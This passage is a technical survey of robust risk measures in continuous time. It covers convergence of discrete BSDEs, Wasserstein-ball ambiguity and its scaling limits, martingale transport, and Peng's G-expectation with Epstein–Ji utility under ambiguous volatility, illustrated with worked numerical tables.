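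With this rescaling, the driver at exposure z is the one-period risk of winning or losing z on a fair coin toss. *Extending Time-consistent Convex Risk Measures from Discrete to Continuous Time*, a set of slides from the same year, gives the formulas, which the table shows for one Brownian motion. The Gini measure has the quadratic penalty (θ/2)E^P[(dQ/dP − 1)²].

| One-period measure | Limiting deduction per unit of time | Equivalent doubt about drift |
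|---|---|---|
| Semideviation, β times the average shortfall below the mean | β\|z\|/2 | κ = β/2 |
| Expected shortfall, α below ½ | \|z\| | κ = 1 |
| Expected shortfall, α of ½ or more | \|z\|(1 − α)/α | κ = (1 − α)/α |
| Gini | z²/(2θ) if \|z\| < θ, otherwise \|z\| − θ/2 | Penalty θh²/2, with h between −1 and 1 |

Averages over the worst 1 per cent and the worst 40 per cent have the same limit, because a coin has only one bad outcome and both averages include nothing else. That limit, κ = 1, is severe, since with σ = 0.2 it allows the yearly drift to be 20 percentage points below the benchmark. A κ of 0.1 requires averaging over the worst 91 per cent. A regulatory tail fraction can therefore be expected to lose its usual meaning when this method is used to carry it into continuous time.

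The Gini measure combines the multiplier penalty with the hard limit of κ-ignorance, so small exposures incur a quadratic deduction and large ones a linear deduction. The hard limit comes from the rescaling, because the factor 1 − h becomes negative if h exceeds 1, and probabilities cannot be negative. When the same penalty with fixed θ applies to 1 − h√Δ, this constraint disappears as Δ shrinks, and only the quadratic term remains, as in Skiadas's result for divergence preferences. Two rescalings of one static measure can therefore give different preferences in continuous time.

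Besides identifying the driver, Stadje proves that if the discrete drivers converge and the discrete payoffs converge in mean square, then the discrete risk measures converge uniformly over time to the solution of the BSDE.

### When a discrete equation fails to converge

A discrete version of a BSDE calculates the exposure Z from next period's values, as in the binary step above, and sets today's value to

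Y(t) = E[Y(t + Δ)] + g(Z)Δ

For Lipschitz drivers, which include κ-ignorance, Briand and colleagues proved that the discrete solutions converge if the random walks, drivers and payoffs do. Convergence is harder to obtain for drivers that grow faster, and *BSΔEs and BSDEs with non-Lipschitz drivers* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2013) gives an example in which it fails completely for the quadratic driver.

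Suppose an insurer must pay 4 if a fair coin comes up heads in all N tosses, with one toss in each period of length 1/N. The insurer's driver is g(z) = z², the multiplier driver with θ = ½ and a plus sign, since the payoff is now a loss. If the liability is a after one more head and zero after a tail, then Z² times the step length is (a/2)², whatever N is. The liability one toss earlier is therefore a/2 + (a/2)². Working backward from the final payment of 4, the liability after each successive run of heads is 6, 12, 42 and 462 at one, two, three and four tosses before the end.

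| Tosses, N | Value with the quadratic driver | Value with the exact exponential formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.65 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 42 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 462 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 53,592 | 2.27 |

The insurer never has to pay more than 4, and the chance of paying anything halves with each additional toss, but the calculated value goes to infinity. This violates monotonicity, because a guaranteed payment of 4 has the value 4.

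The problem comes from the quadratic driver, not the multiplier preference. The driver approximates the preference's exact certainty equivalent only for small one-period stakes, and here the stake in a single toss does not shrink. Chaining the exact certainty equivalent instead gives the right-hand column, which tends to zero as N grows. Anyone computing multiplier preferences on a tree should therefore use the exponential formula in every period.

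The example also shows why quadratic growth is the threshold. If values stay between −D and D, the exposure on a binary tree can be as large as D/√Δ. A driver that grows like |z|^q can then add as much as D^q Δ^(1 − q/2) in one step, which goes to zero with Δ if q is below 2 but not if q equals 2. The problem does not arise in continuous time, where quadratic BSDEs with bounded payoffs have well-behaved solutions under standard conditions.

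Cheridito and Stadje prove convergence for drivers that grow more slowly than z², under regularity conditions, as long as the payoffs are uniformly bounded. If the payoff is a bounded and uniformly continuous function of the path at finitely many dates, the discrete payoff can be the same function of the random walk. If the drivers are also convex in z, convergence holds for any uniformly bounded sequence of discrete payoffs that converges in mean square. The bound is essential, because for every growth exponent q strictly between 1 and 2 they construct payoffs that tend to zero in mean square while the solutions go to infinity.

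In a numerical example with the driver y + K|z|^(3/2), 20 steps come close to the limit when K = 1, but convergence is much slower when K = 5.

### The volatility that every model shares

Consider a contract that pays the quadratic variation of X over the coming year, when the benchmark volatility is a constant 0.2. The payment is 0.04 with certainty under the benchmark and under every alternative in this section, because a change of drift does not affect quadratic variation. Z is therefore zero, and neither κ nor θ lowers the contract's value, however little the decision maker trusts the benchmark. Next year's realised variance is thus known in all of these models, whereas most traders would regard it as uncertain.

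Chen and Epstein, and Hansen and colleagues, both point out this restriction, which follows from Girsanov's theorem. Removing it requires a different kind of model set, such as the one behind Peng's G-expectation, rather than a higher κ or a lower θ.

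## Limits of Wasserstein uncertainty sets

Relative entropy, which cannot express doubt about volatility, compares models through likelihood ratios. The Wasserstein distance compares them by location instead. Picture a distribution as a heap of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance one has to carry the sand to turn one heap into the other:

W_p(μ, ν) = min { (E|Y − Z|^p)^(1/p) : Y has distribution μ, Z has distribution ν }

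The minimum runs over all ways of pairing Y with Z. A larger exponent p gives more weight to large distances, and with p = 2 the average is a root mean square.

Shifting a distribution by b puts it at a Wasserstein distance of |b| from the original. Two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25 are 0.05 apart for p = 2. A coin toss that pays 0.2 or −0.2 is about 0.13 away from the normal distribution with the same mean and variance, although the relative entropy between the two is infinite. The set of all models within a given Wasserstein radius therefore includes models with other volatilities, other shapes and jumps. It seems a natural way to express the doubt about realised variance that drift sets leave out.

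Bartl, Eckstein and Kupper (2020), in *Limits of random walks with distributionally robust transition probabilities*, work out what happens to such a set as the time step shrinks. In every period the decision maker allows each transition law within δΔ of the benchmark's. The one-step rule is

S(Δ)f(x) = max { E[f(x + Z)] : the law of Z is within δΔ of the benchmark law of one step }

This is the highest expected value, which suits a cautious seller who must pay f. A buyer would use the lowest expected value, which is minus the highest expected value of −f. The benchmark is a Lévy process, so its increments are independent and their distribution depends only on the length of the time step. Brownian motion with drift is one example, and others have jumps. The exponent p is greater than 1.

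### Values that fall as the steps get shorter

Bartl and colleagues show that chaining two short steps never gives a higher value than one long step of the same total length. In each step, an opponent picks the worst law. If the opponent moves probability mass by δs on average in the first step and by δ(t − s) in the second, the triangle inequality limits the total to δt, so one long step allows the same result. One long step can also give a higher value, because the opponent can decide how far to move each outcome after seeing all of the period's noise, whereas with short steps most of that noise is still to come.

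Halving the steps therefore never raises the seller's value. The value cannot fall below the benchmark expectation, so it converges as the halving is repeated.

Suppose that X starts at 0 with a volatility of 1, that δ = 0.2 and p = 2, and that the seller must pay X(1)². The theorem does not cover this payoff, because it is unbounded, but it allows explicit calculation. With a single step of one year, the worst law multiplies the noise by 1.2, which raises volatility to 1.2 and the expected payment to 1.44.

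| Steps in the year | Highest value, any law within the radius | Highest value, one drift per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Limit | 1.23 | 1.23 |

In the last column the opponent can only choose a drift between −0.2 and 0.2 at the start of each step. Shorter steps help this opponent because it can change the drift more often. Fuhrmann, Kupper and Nendel (2021) point out in *Wasserstein perturbations of Markovian transition semigroups* that in standard situations the two constructions approach the same limit, one from above and the other from below.

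### The limiting equation

Let u(t, x) be the limiting value with time t to go, and let A be the benchmark's generator. Bartl and colleagues prove that u solves

∂u/∂t = Au + δ|∇u|,  u(0, x) = f(x)

where ∇u is the gradient, or simply the derivative if X is one-dimensional. Since u may have kinks, they use viscosity solutions, which test the equation on smooth functions that touch u from above or below. For a buyer, the last term has a minus sign.

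With a Brownian benchmark of drift b, the equation allows every drift within δ of b and changes nothing else. In one dimension, this is the g-expectation with κ = δ/σ. Bartl and colleagues emphasise that the limit has a single parameter even though the discrete set has no parametric structure.

For the lower bound, the opponent shifts the whole distribution by δΔ in each step, in a direction in which the payoff rises. The shifts add up to δt over time t whatever the step length, so the limit is at least the value they produce. For the upper bound, moving probability mass from y to z changes a smooth f by about ∇f·(z − y). Hölder's inequality bounds the average of this by |∇f| times the Wasserstein distance, so to first order no other law within the radius does better than the shift.

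A softer version replaces the fixed radius with a penalty Δφ(W/Δ) on a law at distance W from the benchmark. The extra term becomes φ\*(|∇u|), where φ\*(w) is the maximum of vw − φ(v) over v ≥ 0. A quadratic penalty φ(v) = θv²/2 gives |∇u|²/(2θ). In one dimension, the multiplier preference gives σ²|∇u|²/(2θ) instead, because relative entropy measures a drift relative to the noise, whereas transport distance measures it in units of X. Doubling the benchmark volatility therefore quadruples the multiplier term but has no direct effect on the transport term.

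### Why only the drift survives

Take σ = 0.2, δ = 0.02 and p = 2. The opponent can use the whole radius to shift the mean, which gives a drift of δ a year at any step length. If the opponent instead uses it all to scale up the noise, the standard deviation of one step rises from σ√Δ to σ√Δ + δΔ, so the yearly volatility becomes σ + δ√Δ.

| Steps per year | Radius δΔ | Largest extra drift, per year | Largest volatility, per year |
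|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.220 |
| 12 | 0.0017 | 0.02 | 0.206 |
| 252 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.201 |

The shift changes the expected value of a smooth function by an amount of order Δ. The stretch changes the variance of the step by 2σδΔ^(3/2) plus a smaller term. Over T/Δ steps, the total change in variance is of order √Δ, which goes to zero. The effects of other changes of shape also vanish in the limit. A daily coin-toss step is about 0.008 away from the normal step with the same variance, which is a hundred times the daily radius. The set around a Gaussian random walk therefore does not contain the binomial tree that converges to the same Brownian motion.

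Rare jumps also vanish in the limit if p > 1. A jump of 1 in X with probability ε corresponds to a distance of ε^(1/p), so ε can be at most (δΔ)^p and the yearly jump rate is at most of order Δ^(p−1). If p = 1, jumps of size 1 could arrive at a rate of δ a year for every step length, and the limit would include uncertainty about jumps.

A radius proportional to Δ gives a finite answer, and it also matches the error in estimates from data. Someone with T years of observations has T/Δ increments, so the standard error of the mean of one step is σΔ/√T and that of its standard deviation is about σΔ/√(2T), both proportional to Δ. With σ = 0.2, 25 years of daily data give the yearly volatility a standard error of only 0.002, against the 0.04 found earlier for the drift. The linear radius is therefore reasonable for someone whose doubts come only from a limited sample of an unchanging process, but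 not for someone who fears that volatility may be different next year.

### Other benchmarks, and decisions along the way

Fuhrmann and colleagues (2021) extend the result to benchmarks of the form ψ_t(x) + Y_t, a deterministic function of the current state plus noise that does not depend on that state. This covers finite- and infinite-dimensional Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, which drift back towards a mean, and geometric Brownian motion if one measures distance on a logarithmic scale. The extra term is again φ\* applied to the size of the derivative, and the limit does not depend on how one divides the time interval.

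These results belong to a wider theory of chained one-step rules. Blessing and Kupper (2022), in *Nonlinear semigroups and limit theorems for convex expectations*, show that, for convex rules, the one-step rule's time derivative at zero on smooth functions determines the limit. This makes the one-period test a theorem under their conditions. Bartl and colleagues had left the speed of convergence open. Blessing, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence rates for Chernoff-type approximations of convex monotone semigroups*, supply explicit rates. With n steps and a bounded Lipschitz payoff, the error is at most c·n^(−γ), for constants they determine.

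Convexity fails once the decision maker can also act. In Nendel, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling limits of multi-period distributionally robust optimization problems*, the decision maker chooses an action a in each period to keep an expected cost low, and the opponent then picks the worst law within δΔ of the one that a would produce. The values still fall as the steps get shorter. The limit solves

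∂v/∂t = min over a { A^a v } + δ|∇v|

where A^a is the generator under action a. For a controlled Brownian motion, this is the value of a continuous-time problem in which the opponent may add any drift of size up to δ. Games of this kind usually lead to an equation in which the two players' choices interact. Here the opponent's term does not involve a, so the equation contains only an ordinary minimum over actions.

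That simplification can remove the effect of ambiguity on portfolio choice. Let the state be the logarithm of an investor's wealth and the action the share held in stocks. The radius is the same for every share, so the investor doubts the growth of wealth as much when holding only the safe asset as when holding stocks. With relative risk aversion of 2 and the stock from the earlier examples, the best share is 50 per cent with or without ambiguity, whereas κ-ignorance with κ = 0.1 halves it. To make ambiguity discourage stockholding, one has to put the Wasserstein set around the stock's return, so that doubt about wealth grows with the position.

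### A limit without noise

Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, study systems whose state moves by Δ·f(x, u, w) in one step, where u is the control and w a random disturbance. The law of w lies within a fixed radius θ of a nominal law, such as the empirical distribution of past disturbances. Because the random part of each movement is also of order Δ, independent shocks average out and no diffusion remains in the limit. The opponent then chooses a law for w at each instant, and the state moves at the average velocity under that law. The equation for the value therefore has only first derivatives.

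At a fixed step, a recursion that averages future values over the random next states differs from one that evaluates the future at the average next state. Gim and colleagues prove that the two recursions have the same limit as the step shrinks to zero. In a numerical test with 15 possible laws, the largest gap between them fell from 0.12 at Δ = 0.4 to 0.006 at Δ = 0.025, roughly in proportion to the step.

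If f is linear in w, only the mean of w matters, and the set of laws reduces to a ball of means with radius θ. For example, suppose the velocity is u + w, with u in [−1, 1]. Ambiguity then has the same effect as shrinking the controller's range to [−(1 − θ), 1 − θ]. At θ = 1 the controller and the opponent cancel out, and for larger θ the opponent is stronger.

When the disturbance enters nonlinearly, as in the velocity u + tanh(w), the opponent gains little by moving probability mass at large |w|, where tanh is nearly flat. At θ = 0.5 the system's worst-case speed of recovery is 0.141, whereas shifting the whole distribution uniformly gives 0.191, about 36 per cent too fast. This is consistent with the result of Bartl and colleagues, because their radius shrinks with the step and a smooth payoff is almost linear over such short distances. Here the law of w does not shrink, so the curvature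 of tanh still matters in the limit. The limit again contains a range of drifts, but finding that range requires solving the transport problem.

Gim and colleagues also estimated the nominal law from simulated samples. The median error in the robust value fell from 0.159 with 10 observations to 0.013 with 1,000, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They used a bootstrap to choose a radius for which the uncertainty set should contain the true law in 90 per cent of samples. The set contained it in only 81.5 per cent of samples with 10 observations, but in 89.1 per cent with 1,000.

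More ambiguity can make a policy more aggressive in some states and less aggressive in others. In their two-product inventory model, when the first product's stock was zero and the second's was 0.5, raising θ from 0 to 0.4 increased production of the first from 0.51 to 0.79 of capacity. But it also lowered the largest backlog at which the firm produced at full capacity from 2.04 to 1.41. The cost of a backlog levels off as it grows, so catching up from a large one brings little benefit, and discounting reduces that benefit further.

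### Keeping doubt about volatility

For ambiguity about volatility to remain in the limit, the radius must be of order √Δ, like the noise. Suppose the radius is r√Δ with r = 0.15, and σ = 0.2. If nothing else restricts the laws, the opponent can shift the mean by r√Δ in every step, which amounts to a drift of r/√Δ a year. This drift is 2.4 with daily steps and grows without bound as Δ shrinks, as in the ambiguous random walk with a fixed band of probabilities.

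Holding the mean fixed removes the explosion. With p = 2, the opponent can still scale the noise up or down, which gives yearly volatilities from 0.05 to 0.35. The variance of each step changes by an amount of order Δ, so the effect remains in the continuous-time limit.

Bartl and colleagues mention this restriction as a possible extension, along with a stricter one, the martingale version of the Wasserstein distance. Under the stricter rule, mass from any point may spread out, but its average destination must be its starting point. *Risk measures based on weak optimal transport* (2023) uses a theorem by Strassen to describe the laws that this permits. Mass can be moved from μ to ν in this way exactly when the two are in convex order, which means that every convex payoff has at least as high an expected value under ν as under μ.

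For the martingale version with a Brownian benchmark, Bartl and colleagues guessed that a radius of δΔ² would lead to the equation

∂u/∂t = Au + δ|∇²u|

where ∇²u is the matrix of second derivatives. They offered it as a conjecture, noting that their methods could prove it only with an unnatural change to the one-step rule.

Fuhrmann, Kupper and Nendel (2026) later settled the main question in *An optimal transport foundation for a class of dynamically consistent risk measures*, proving that martingale transport produces a second-order term, G(∇²u), and that the chained values converge. But the result differs from the guess in both the scaling and the form of the new term.

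In the theorem, the penalty depends on |z − y|²/(2Δ), so probability mass moves by distances of order √Δ. If a radius of δΔ² limits the distance itself, it adds at most δ²Δ⁴ to the variance of a step, which is far too little to affect the continuous-time limit.

Because probability mass can only spread, volatility can rise above the benchmark but never fall below it. The opponent therefore gains nothing where u is concave, so the absolute value is also wrong. If the mass can move by at most r√Δ, the extra term in one dimension is ½r² max(u″, 0). In several dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of ∇²u replaces u″. The opponent attains this term by adding an independent coin toss of ±r√Δ to each step.

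With the numbers above, the variances add up to 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, so the yearly volatility lies between 0.20 and 0.25. For the payoff X(1)², starting from 0, a cautious seller would ask for 0.0625, but an equally cautious buyer would pay the full benchmark value of 0.04. Martingale transport therefore cannot represent a buyer's fear that volatility will be lower than expected. The set that fixes only the mean allows lower volatilities, but the theorem does not cover it.

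At this scale, jumps can again remain in the limit if p = 2. The opponent could move X by 1 with probability r²Δ in each step, so jumps would arrive at a rate of r² a year however short the steps were. Fuhrmann and colleagues exclude this by requiring the penalty to grow faster than the square of the distance, which for the martingale Wasserstein distance means p > 2.

For a Brownian benchmark, the limit resembles Peng's G-expectation, but with a penalty on volatility instead of a fixed range. In *Weak Approximation of G-Expectations*, Dolinsky, Nutz and Soner (2011) specify the uncertainty about the conditional variance of each increment directly, without transport distances, and their discrete expectations converge to the G-expectation itself.

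## Ambiguity about volatility: constructing the G-expectation

Suppose the decision maker knows that a quantity X starts at 0, has no drift and always has a yearly volatility between σ̲ = 0.15 and σ̄ = 0.25. Within that range, the volatility may change at any time and in any way. If the volatility is constant, it can be computed exactly from the quadratic variation of a path, which over a year is 0.0225 for a volatility of 0.15 and 0.0625 for 0.25. The models with these two constant volatilities therefore give probability one to sets of paths that do not overlap, which means they are mutually singular.

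The average of two singular models can still serve as their reference probability, because it gives an event probability zero exactly when both models do. Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, note that such a reference exists for any finite or countable set of models. No such reference exists here. Each constant volatility between 0.15 and 0.25 has its own set of paths, and these uncountably many sets do not overlap. A single probability can give positive weight to only countably many of them, so any proposed reference would give probability zero to the whole set of paths belonging to some of the models.

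Other pairs of models partly overlap. If one model has a volatility of 0.2 all year, and another switches from 0.2 to 0.25 at midyear only if X has fallen by then, both assign the same probability to any set of paths on which X has risen by midyear.

### What replaces "almost surely"

In ordinary probability theory, a statement holds almost surely if it fails with probability zero. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008), in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*, work instead with the highest probability of an event over the set of models:

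c(A) = sup { P(A) : P in the set }

An event A is polar if c(A) = 0. A statement holds quasi-surely if it fails only on a polar event, which means it holds almost surely under every model. In the example, the quadratic variation over the year lies between 0.0225 and 0.0625 quasi-surely. The event that it equals 0.04 and the complement of that event both have an upper probability of 1.

Upper probabilities determine which events the decision maker can ignore, but they do not contain enough information to value payoffs. Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, therefore starts from expectations. One of his examples is a box of 100 balls with equal numbers of white and black, between 20 and 25 of each, and the rest yellow. A bet pays 1 on white and −1 on black, so its mean is zero for every composition, while its variance lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If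 the numbers of white and black balls can instead vary separately from 20 to 25, the highest mean of the bet rises to 0.05, even though the upper probability of every colour and of every pair of colours stays the same.

### The function G and the G-normal distribution

Peng's construction needs only one function to describe the ambiguity. Without drift, the expected value of a smooth function v changes by about ½σ²v″Δ over a short step, and the highest change over the permitted volatilities is G(v″)Δ, where

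G(a) = ½(σ̄²a⁺ − σ̲²a⁻)

Here a⁺ = max(a, 0) and a⁻ = max(−a, 0). With the volatilities above, G(1) = 0.03125 and G(−1) = −0.01125. If σ̲ and σ̄ were equal, G would be a straight line, so the kink at zero is the only sign of ambiguity in G.

Let u(t, x) be the highest expected value of φ(X) when X is now at x and has time t to run. It solves what Peng calls the G-heat equation:

∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²),  u(0, x) = φ(x)

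The equation has exactly one viscosity solution, which is smooth if σ̲ is positive. If only one volatility is possible, the equation is the ordinary heat equation, and its solution is an average of φ over a normal distribution. By analogy, Peng calls a variable ξ G-normal if the highest expected value of φ(ξ), written Ê[φ(ξ)], equals u(1, 0) for every φ in a broad class of functions.

Peng also defines G-normality without an equation, using a property of ordinary normal variables with mean zero. If ξ′ is an independent copy of such a variable ξ, then aξ + bξ′ has the same distribution as √(a² + b²) ξ for all positive a and b. In his definition, two variables have the same distribution if Ê gives the same value for both for every φ. The variable ξ′ is independent of ξ if one can take the highest expectation first over ξ′, with ξ held fixed, and then over ξ.

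The property excludes doubt about the mean. With a = b = 1 it gives 2Ê[ξ] = √2 Ê[ξ], so Ê[ξ] = 0, and the same holds for −ξ. It also leads back to the equation. Put u(t, x) = Ê[φ(x + √t ξ)]. The property then gives

u(t + s, x) = Ê[u(t, x + √s ξ)]

For small s, the expression inside the brackets is approximately u + √s ξu′ + ½sξ²u″. The second term has mean zero in every model, so it drops out. The third contributes sG(u″), because the highest mean of ξ² across the models is σ̄² and the lowest is σ̲².

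### How curvature selects the volatility

If φ is convex, u(t, x) is convex in x at every t, so its second derivative is never negative and G involves only σ̄². The highest expected value is then the one under a normal distribution with volatility σ̄. If φ is concave, the highest expected value is the one with volatility σ̲. For example, the fourth power is convex, so its highest mean is 3σ̄⁴, or 0.0117, and its lowest is 3σ̲⁴, or 0.0015. Peng suggests that such results explain why normal distributions with a carefully chosen volatility so often work for traders, but he warns that using them is risky for anyone who does not know why they work.

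It fails for payoffs that are convex in one region and concave in another. Take

φ(x) = x⁺ − (x − 2)⁺

which is zero below 0, rises with x from 0 to 2 and stays at 2 above that. Let X start at 0 and take two steps, each up or down with equal probability. If both steps have size 1, X ends at −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the expected payoff is 0.5. If both have size 2, X ends at −4, 0 or 4, and the expected payoff is again 0.5.

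Now let the size change between steps, and work backwards.

| Position after one step | Expected payoff, next step of size 1 | Expected payoff, next step of size 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A first step of size 1 leads to 1 or −1, and a first step of size 2 leads to 2 or −2. In both cases, the highest expected payoffs from the two points average 0.75. The highest expected payoff overall is therefore 0.75, which is 50% higher than either constant step size gives. The model that attains it uses large steps where the payoff curves upwards and small steps where it levels off. Someone who tried only constant volatilities would wrongly conclude that volatility does not matter for this payoff.

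The same thing happens in continuous time. Let a bet pay 1 if X is above its starting point after a year. Every constant volatility gives a probability of ½. The highest probability comes from a volatility of σ̄ while X is below the starting point and σ̲ while it is above. On each side the G-heat equation is then an ordinary heat equation, and matching the slopes at the starting point gives

σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲) = 0.625

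The lowest probability is 0.375, and by symmetry the range is the same for the opposite bet. An ambiguity-averse buyer therefore values either bet at 0.375, but values an equivalent bet with known odds at 0.5. This is Ellsberg's pattern, and it appears here even though the drift is known.

A G-normal variable ξ can also be skewed. ξ and −ξ have the same distribution, and ξ³ has mean zero under every constant volatility, but Peng points out that Ê[ξ³] is positive. If volatility is 0.25 for the first half of the year, then 0.25 if X has risen and 0.15 if it has fallen, the mean of X³ at the end of the year is already 0.0042.

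### Payoffs that depend on the path

Many payoffs depend on X at several dates. Peng first considers functions of finitely many increments,

F = φ(X(t₁), X(t₂) − X(t₁), …, X(tₙ) − X(tₙ₋₁))

Peng replaces the last increment by √(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) times a G-normal variable and takes the highest expectation with the earlier increments held fixed, which leaves a function of one fewer argument. Repeating this down to the first increment gives Ê[F], the G-expectation. Stopping at date t gives the conditional G-expectation at t, which is a function of the path so far. The tower property, his version of the law of iterated expectations, holds by construction. He then extends both expectations to limits of such payoffs, using Ê[|F|] as the norm.

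Consider a contract on the squared change in X over the second half of the year. The holder receives this amount if X rose in the first half and must pay it if X fell. At midyear, the contract's highest expected value is 0.0625/2 = 0.03125 after a rise and −0.0225/2 = −0.01125 after a fall. The highest probability of a rise is 0.625, so the G-expectation today is

0.625 × 0.03125 − 0.375 × 0.01125 ≈ 0.0153

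Under any constant volatility, the contract has an expected value of zero.

Under this expectation, X is a G-Brownian motion. Its increments are independent of the past, and an increment over time s is distributed like √s ξ. Peng also proves a converse. Suppose a process starts at 0 and has independent and identically distributed increments under a sublinear expectation, and its mean is zero with no ambiguity about the mean. The process is a G-Brownian motion if Ê[|X(t)|³]/t tends to zero with t. This last condition rules out jumps. If jumps of size 1 arrived at a rate of λ a year, the ratio would tend to λ rather than zero.

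The quadratic variation of a G-Brownian motion, written ⟨X⟩, is itself uncertain, and its increments are again independent and identically distributed. Ambiguity about drift did not affect the value of a contract that pays next year's quadratic variation, but under ambiguity about volatility, a buyer who fears the worst values it at 0.0225 and an equally cautious seller asks for 0.0625. For a payoff that depends only on ⟨X⟩(1), constant volatilities give the highest and lowest values. An option that pays the excess of ⟨X⟩(1) over 0.04 has a highest value of 0.0225 and a lowest value of zero.

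Much of stochastic calculus carries over, with ⟨X⟩ taking the place of time in the second-order term of Itô's formula:

f(X(t)) = f(0) + ∫ f′(X) dX + ½ ∫ f″(X) d⟨X⟩

The representation of payoffs changes more. In a BSDE, a single integral accounts for all the surprises. Under the G-expectation, a suitably integrable payoff splits into three parts:

F = Ê[F] + ∫ Z dX − K(T)

K starts at zero and never decreases, and it stays at zero under any model that attains the highest value. For F = X(1)², Itô's formula gives Z = 2X and K(t) = σ̄²t − ⟨X⟩(t), which is the amount by which the realised variance has fallen short of its maximum by time t.

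### The set of models behind the expectation

Peng defines the G-expectation through an equation, without naming any probability models. Denis and colleagues identify a set of them. Let B be an ordinary Brownian motion, and let θ be any process that stays between σ̲ and σ̄ and depends only on the past of B. Each θ produces a path X^θ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ θ dB, which is a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is always zero. Their representation theorem is

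Ê[F] = sup { E[F(X^θ)] : all such θ }

The proof treats θ as the control of an imaginary opponent. For a payoff φ(X(T)), let v(t, x) be the highest expected value the opponent can reach from x at date t. If one choice of θ is better after some histories and a second is better after the others, the opponent can combine the better parts into a third. The problem therefore splits into periods:

v(t, x) = sup over θ of E[v(t + h, x + ∫ θ dB)]

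where the integral runs from t to t + h. Expanding over a short h shows that v solves the G-heat equation with time reversed, and since that equation has only one solution, v must agree with Peng's u. Applying the argument to one increment after another covers several dates. *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G-Brownian Motion* (2009) contains a shorter, more elementary proof.

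Rectangularity is the freedom to combine choices of θ. The set of constant volatilities is not rectangular, which causes the gaps in the examples above.

Adding the limits of these models makes the set compact, so for every bounded continuous payoff some model attains the highest expected value. But working without a reference probability narrows the class of payoffs. In the ordinary theory, continuous payoffs can approximate every bounded measurable payoff. Denis and colleagues show that here they can approximate only quasi-continuous payoffs, which are continuous outside an open set of arbitrarily small upper probability. A bet that pays 1 if ⟨X⟩(1) is exactly 0.04 is outside this class, because its expected value is one under a constant variance of 0.04 but zero under every other constant variance, however close.

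Peng's convention suits a cautious seller. An ambiguity-averse buyer instead values F at −Ê[−F]. This reverses the roles of the two volatilities, so the buyer values a convex payoff at σ̲ and a concave one at σ̄. The table gives the lowest and highest expected values over one year.

| Payoff | Constant volatilities only | All volatilities from 0.15 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| \|X\| | 0.120 to 0.199 | 0.120 to 0.199 |
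| X² | 0.0225 to 0.0625 | 0.0225 to 0.0625 |
| 1 if X is above 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Second-half squared change, with the sign of the first-half move | 0 | −0.0153 to 0.0153 |

With several quantities, the correlations between them can be ambiguous too. Peng (2006), in *Multi-Dimensional G–Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus under G–Expectation*, replaces the interval of volatilities with a set of matrices. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both have a known volatility of 0.2, but their correlation may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. After a year, the variance of their sum lies between 0.08 and 0.12 and that of their difference between 0.04 and 0.08, so the worst correlation for one position is the best for the other. For an ordinary Brownian motion, one can always change coordinates to make the components independent, but Peng notes that this is generally impossible for a G-Brownian motion.

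### Utility with ambiguous drift and volatility

Larry Epstein and Shaolin Ji turned this mathematics into a model of preferences. In *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time*, they motivate the model with a sequence of urns, each with 100 balls. Drawing a red ball moves X up by √Δ, a green ball moves it down by √Δ, and a yellow ball leaves it unchanged. The decision maker knows that each urn has equal numbers of red and green balls and at most 20 yellow ones. Each step therefore has mean zero and variance between 0.8Δ and Δ. The urns may differ in composition, and earlier draws give no information about the next one.

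The general model starts from a set of permitted pairs of drift and volatility, which may depend on the date and on the path so far. Every rule that picks a permitted pair after every history defines a diffusion, and its law is one of the decision maker's models. If only the drift varies, this is the model of Chen and Epstein, and if only the volatility varies within a fixed range, it is Peng's. If the drift lies between −κ and κ and the volatility separately between σ̲ and σ̄, the generator for an ambiguity-averse decision maker is

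−κ|v′| + min { ½σ²v″ : σ̲ ≤ σ ≤ σ̄ }

The two can also move together. One of their examples permits the pairs

μ = μ₀ + z,  σ² = σ₀² + 2z/γ,  0 ≤ z ≤ z̄

If an investor with risk aversion γ values a position at its mean minus γ/2 times its variance, one unit is worth the same to her under all these models, because the higher mean exactly offsets the higher variance. For a smaller long position the worst case is z = 0, and for a larger one it is z = z̄.

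Another use is to guard against choosing the wrong one of two econometric models of volatility. Epstein and Ji permit every volatility process that stays between the two models' current values. Giving each model a probability of one half would still treat it as certain that one of them is right. In general, the worst case follows one model in some circumstances and the other in the rest, so neither model alone describes it.

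Utility satisfies the same kind of equation as before, with the G-expectation or its generalisation in place of a fixed set of equivalent models:

V(t) = −Ê[ −∫ₜᵀ f(c, V) ds | information at t ]

Conditioning is hard because an ordinary conditional expectation is arbitrary on events of probability zero, and an event may have probability zero under one model but not under another. Suppose X has moved with a volatility of 0.25 for half a year. Under the model with a constant volatility of 0.15, this history has probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot update that model. But each of Epstein and Ji's models has a rule specifying a drift and a volatility after every history, including those with probability zero under the model. Epstein and Ji restart the diffusion from the observed path and let it follow this rule, which in this case means a volatility of 0.15 for the rest of the year. The conditional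 value is the worst case over all these continuations. They first define it for bounded and uniformly continuous payoffs, then prove that the definition extends uniquely to a much larger class and obeys the tower property. The equation for V then has exactly one solution, which is recursive.

In this example, half a year of high volatility does not narrow the range for the next half-year. A range that depends on the path could capture learning, but the theory gives no rule for how it should do so. Whether people can in fact learn volatility from data is a question about the choice of model.

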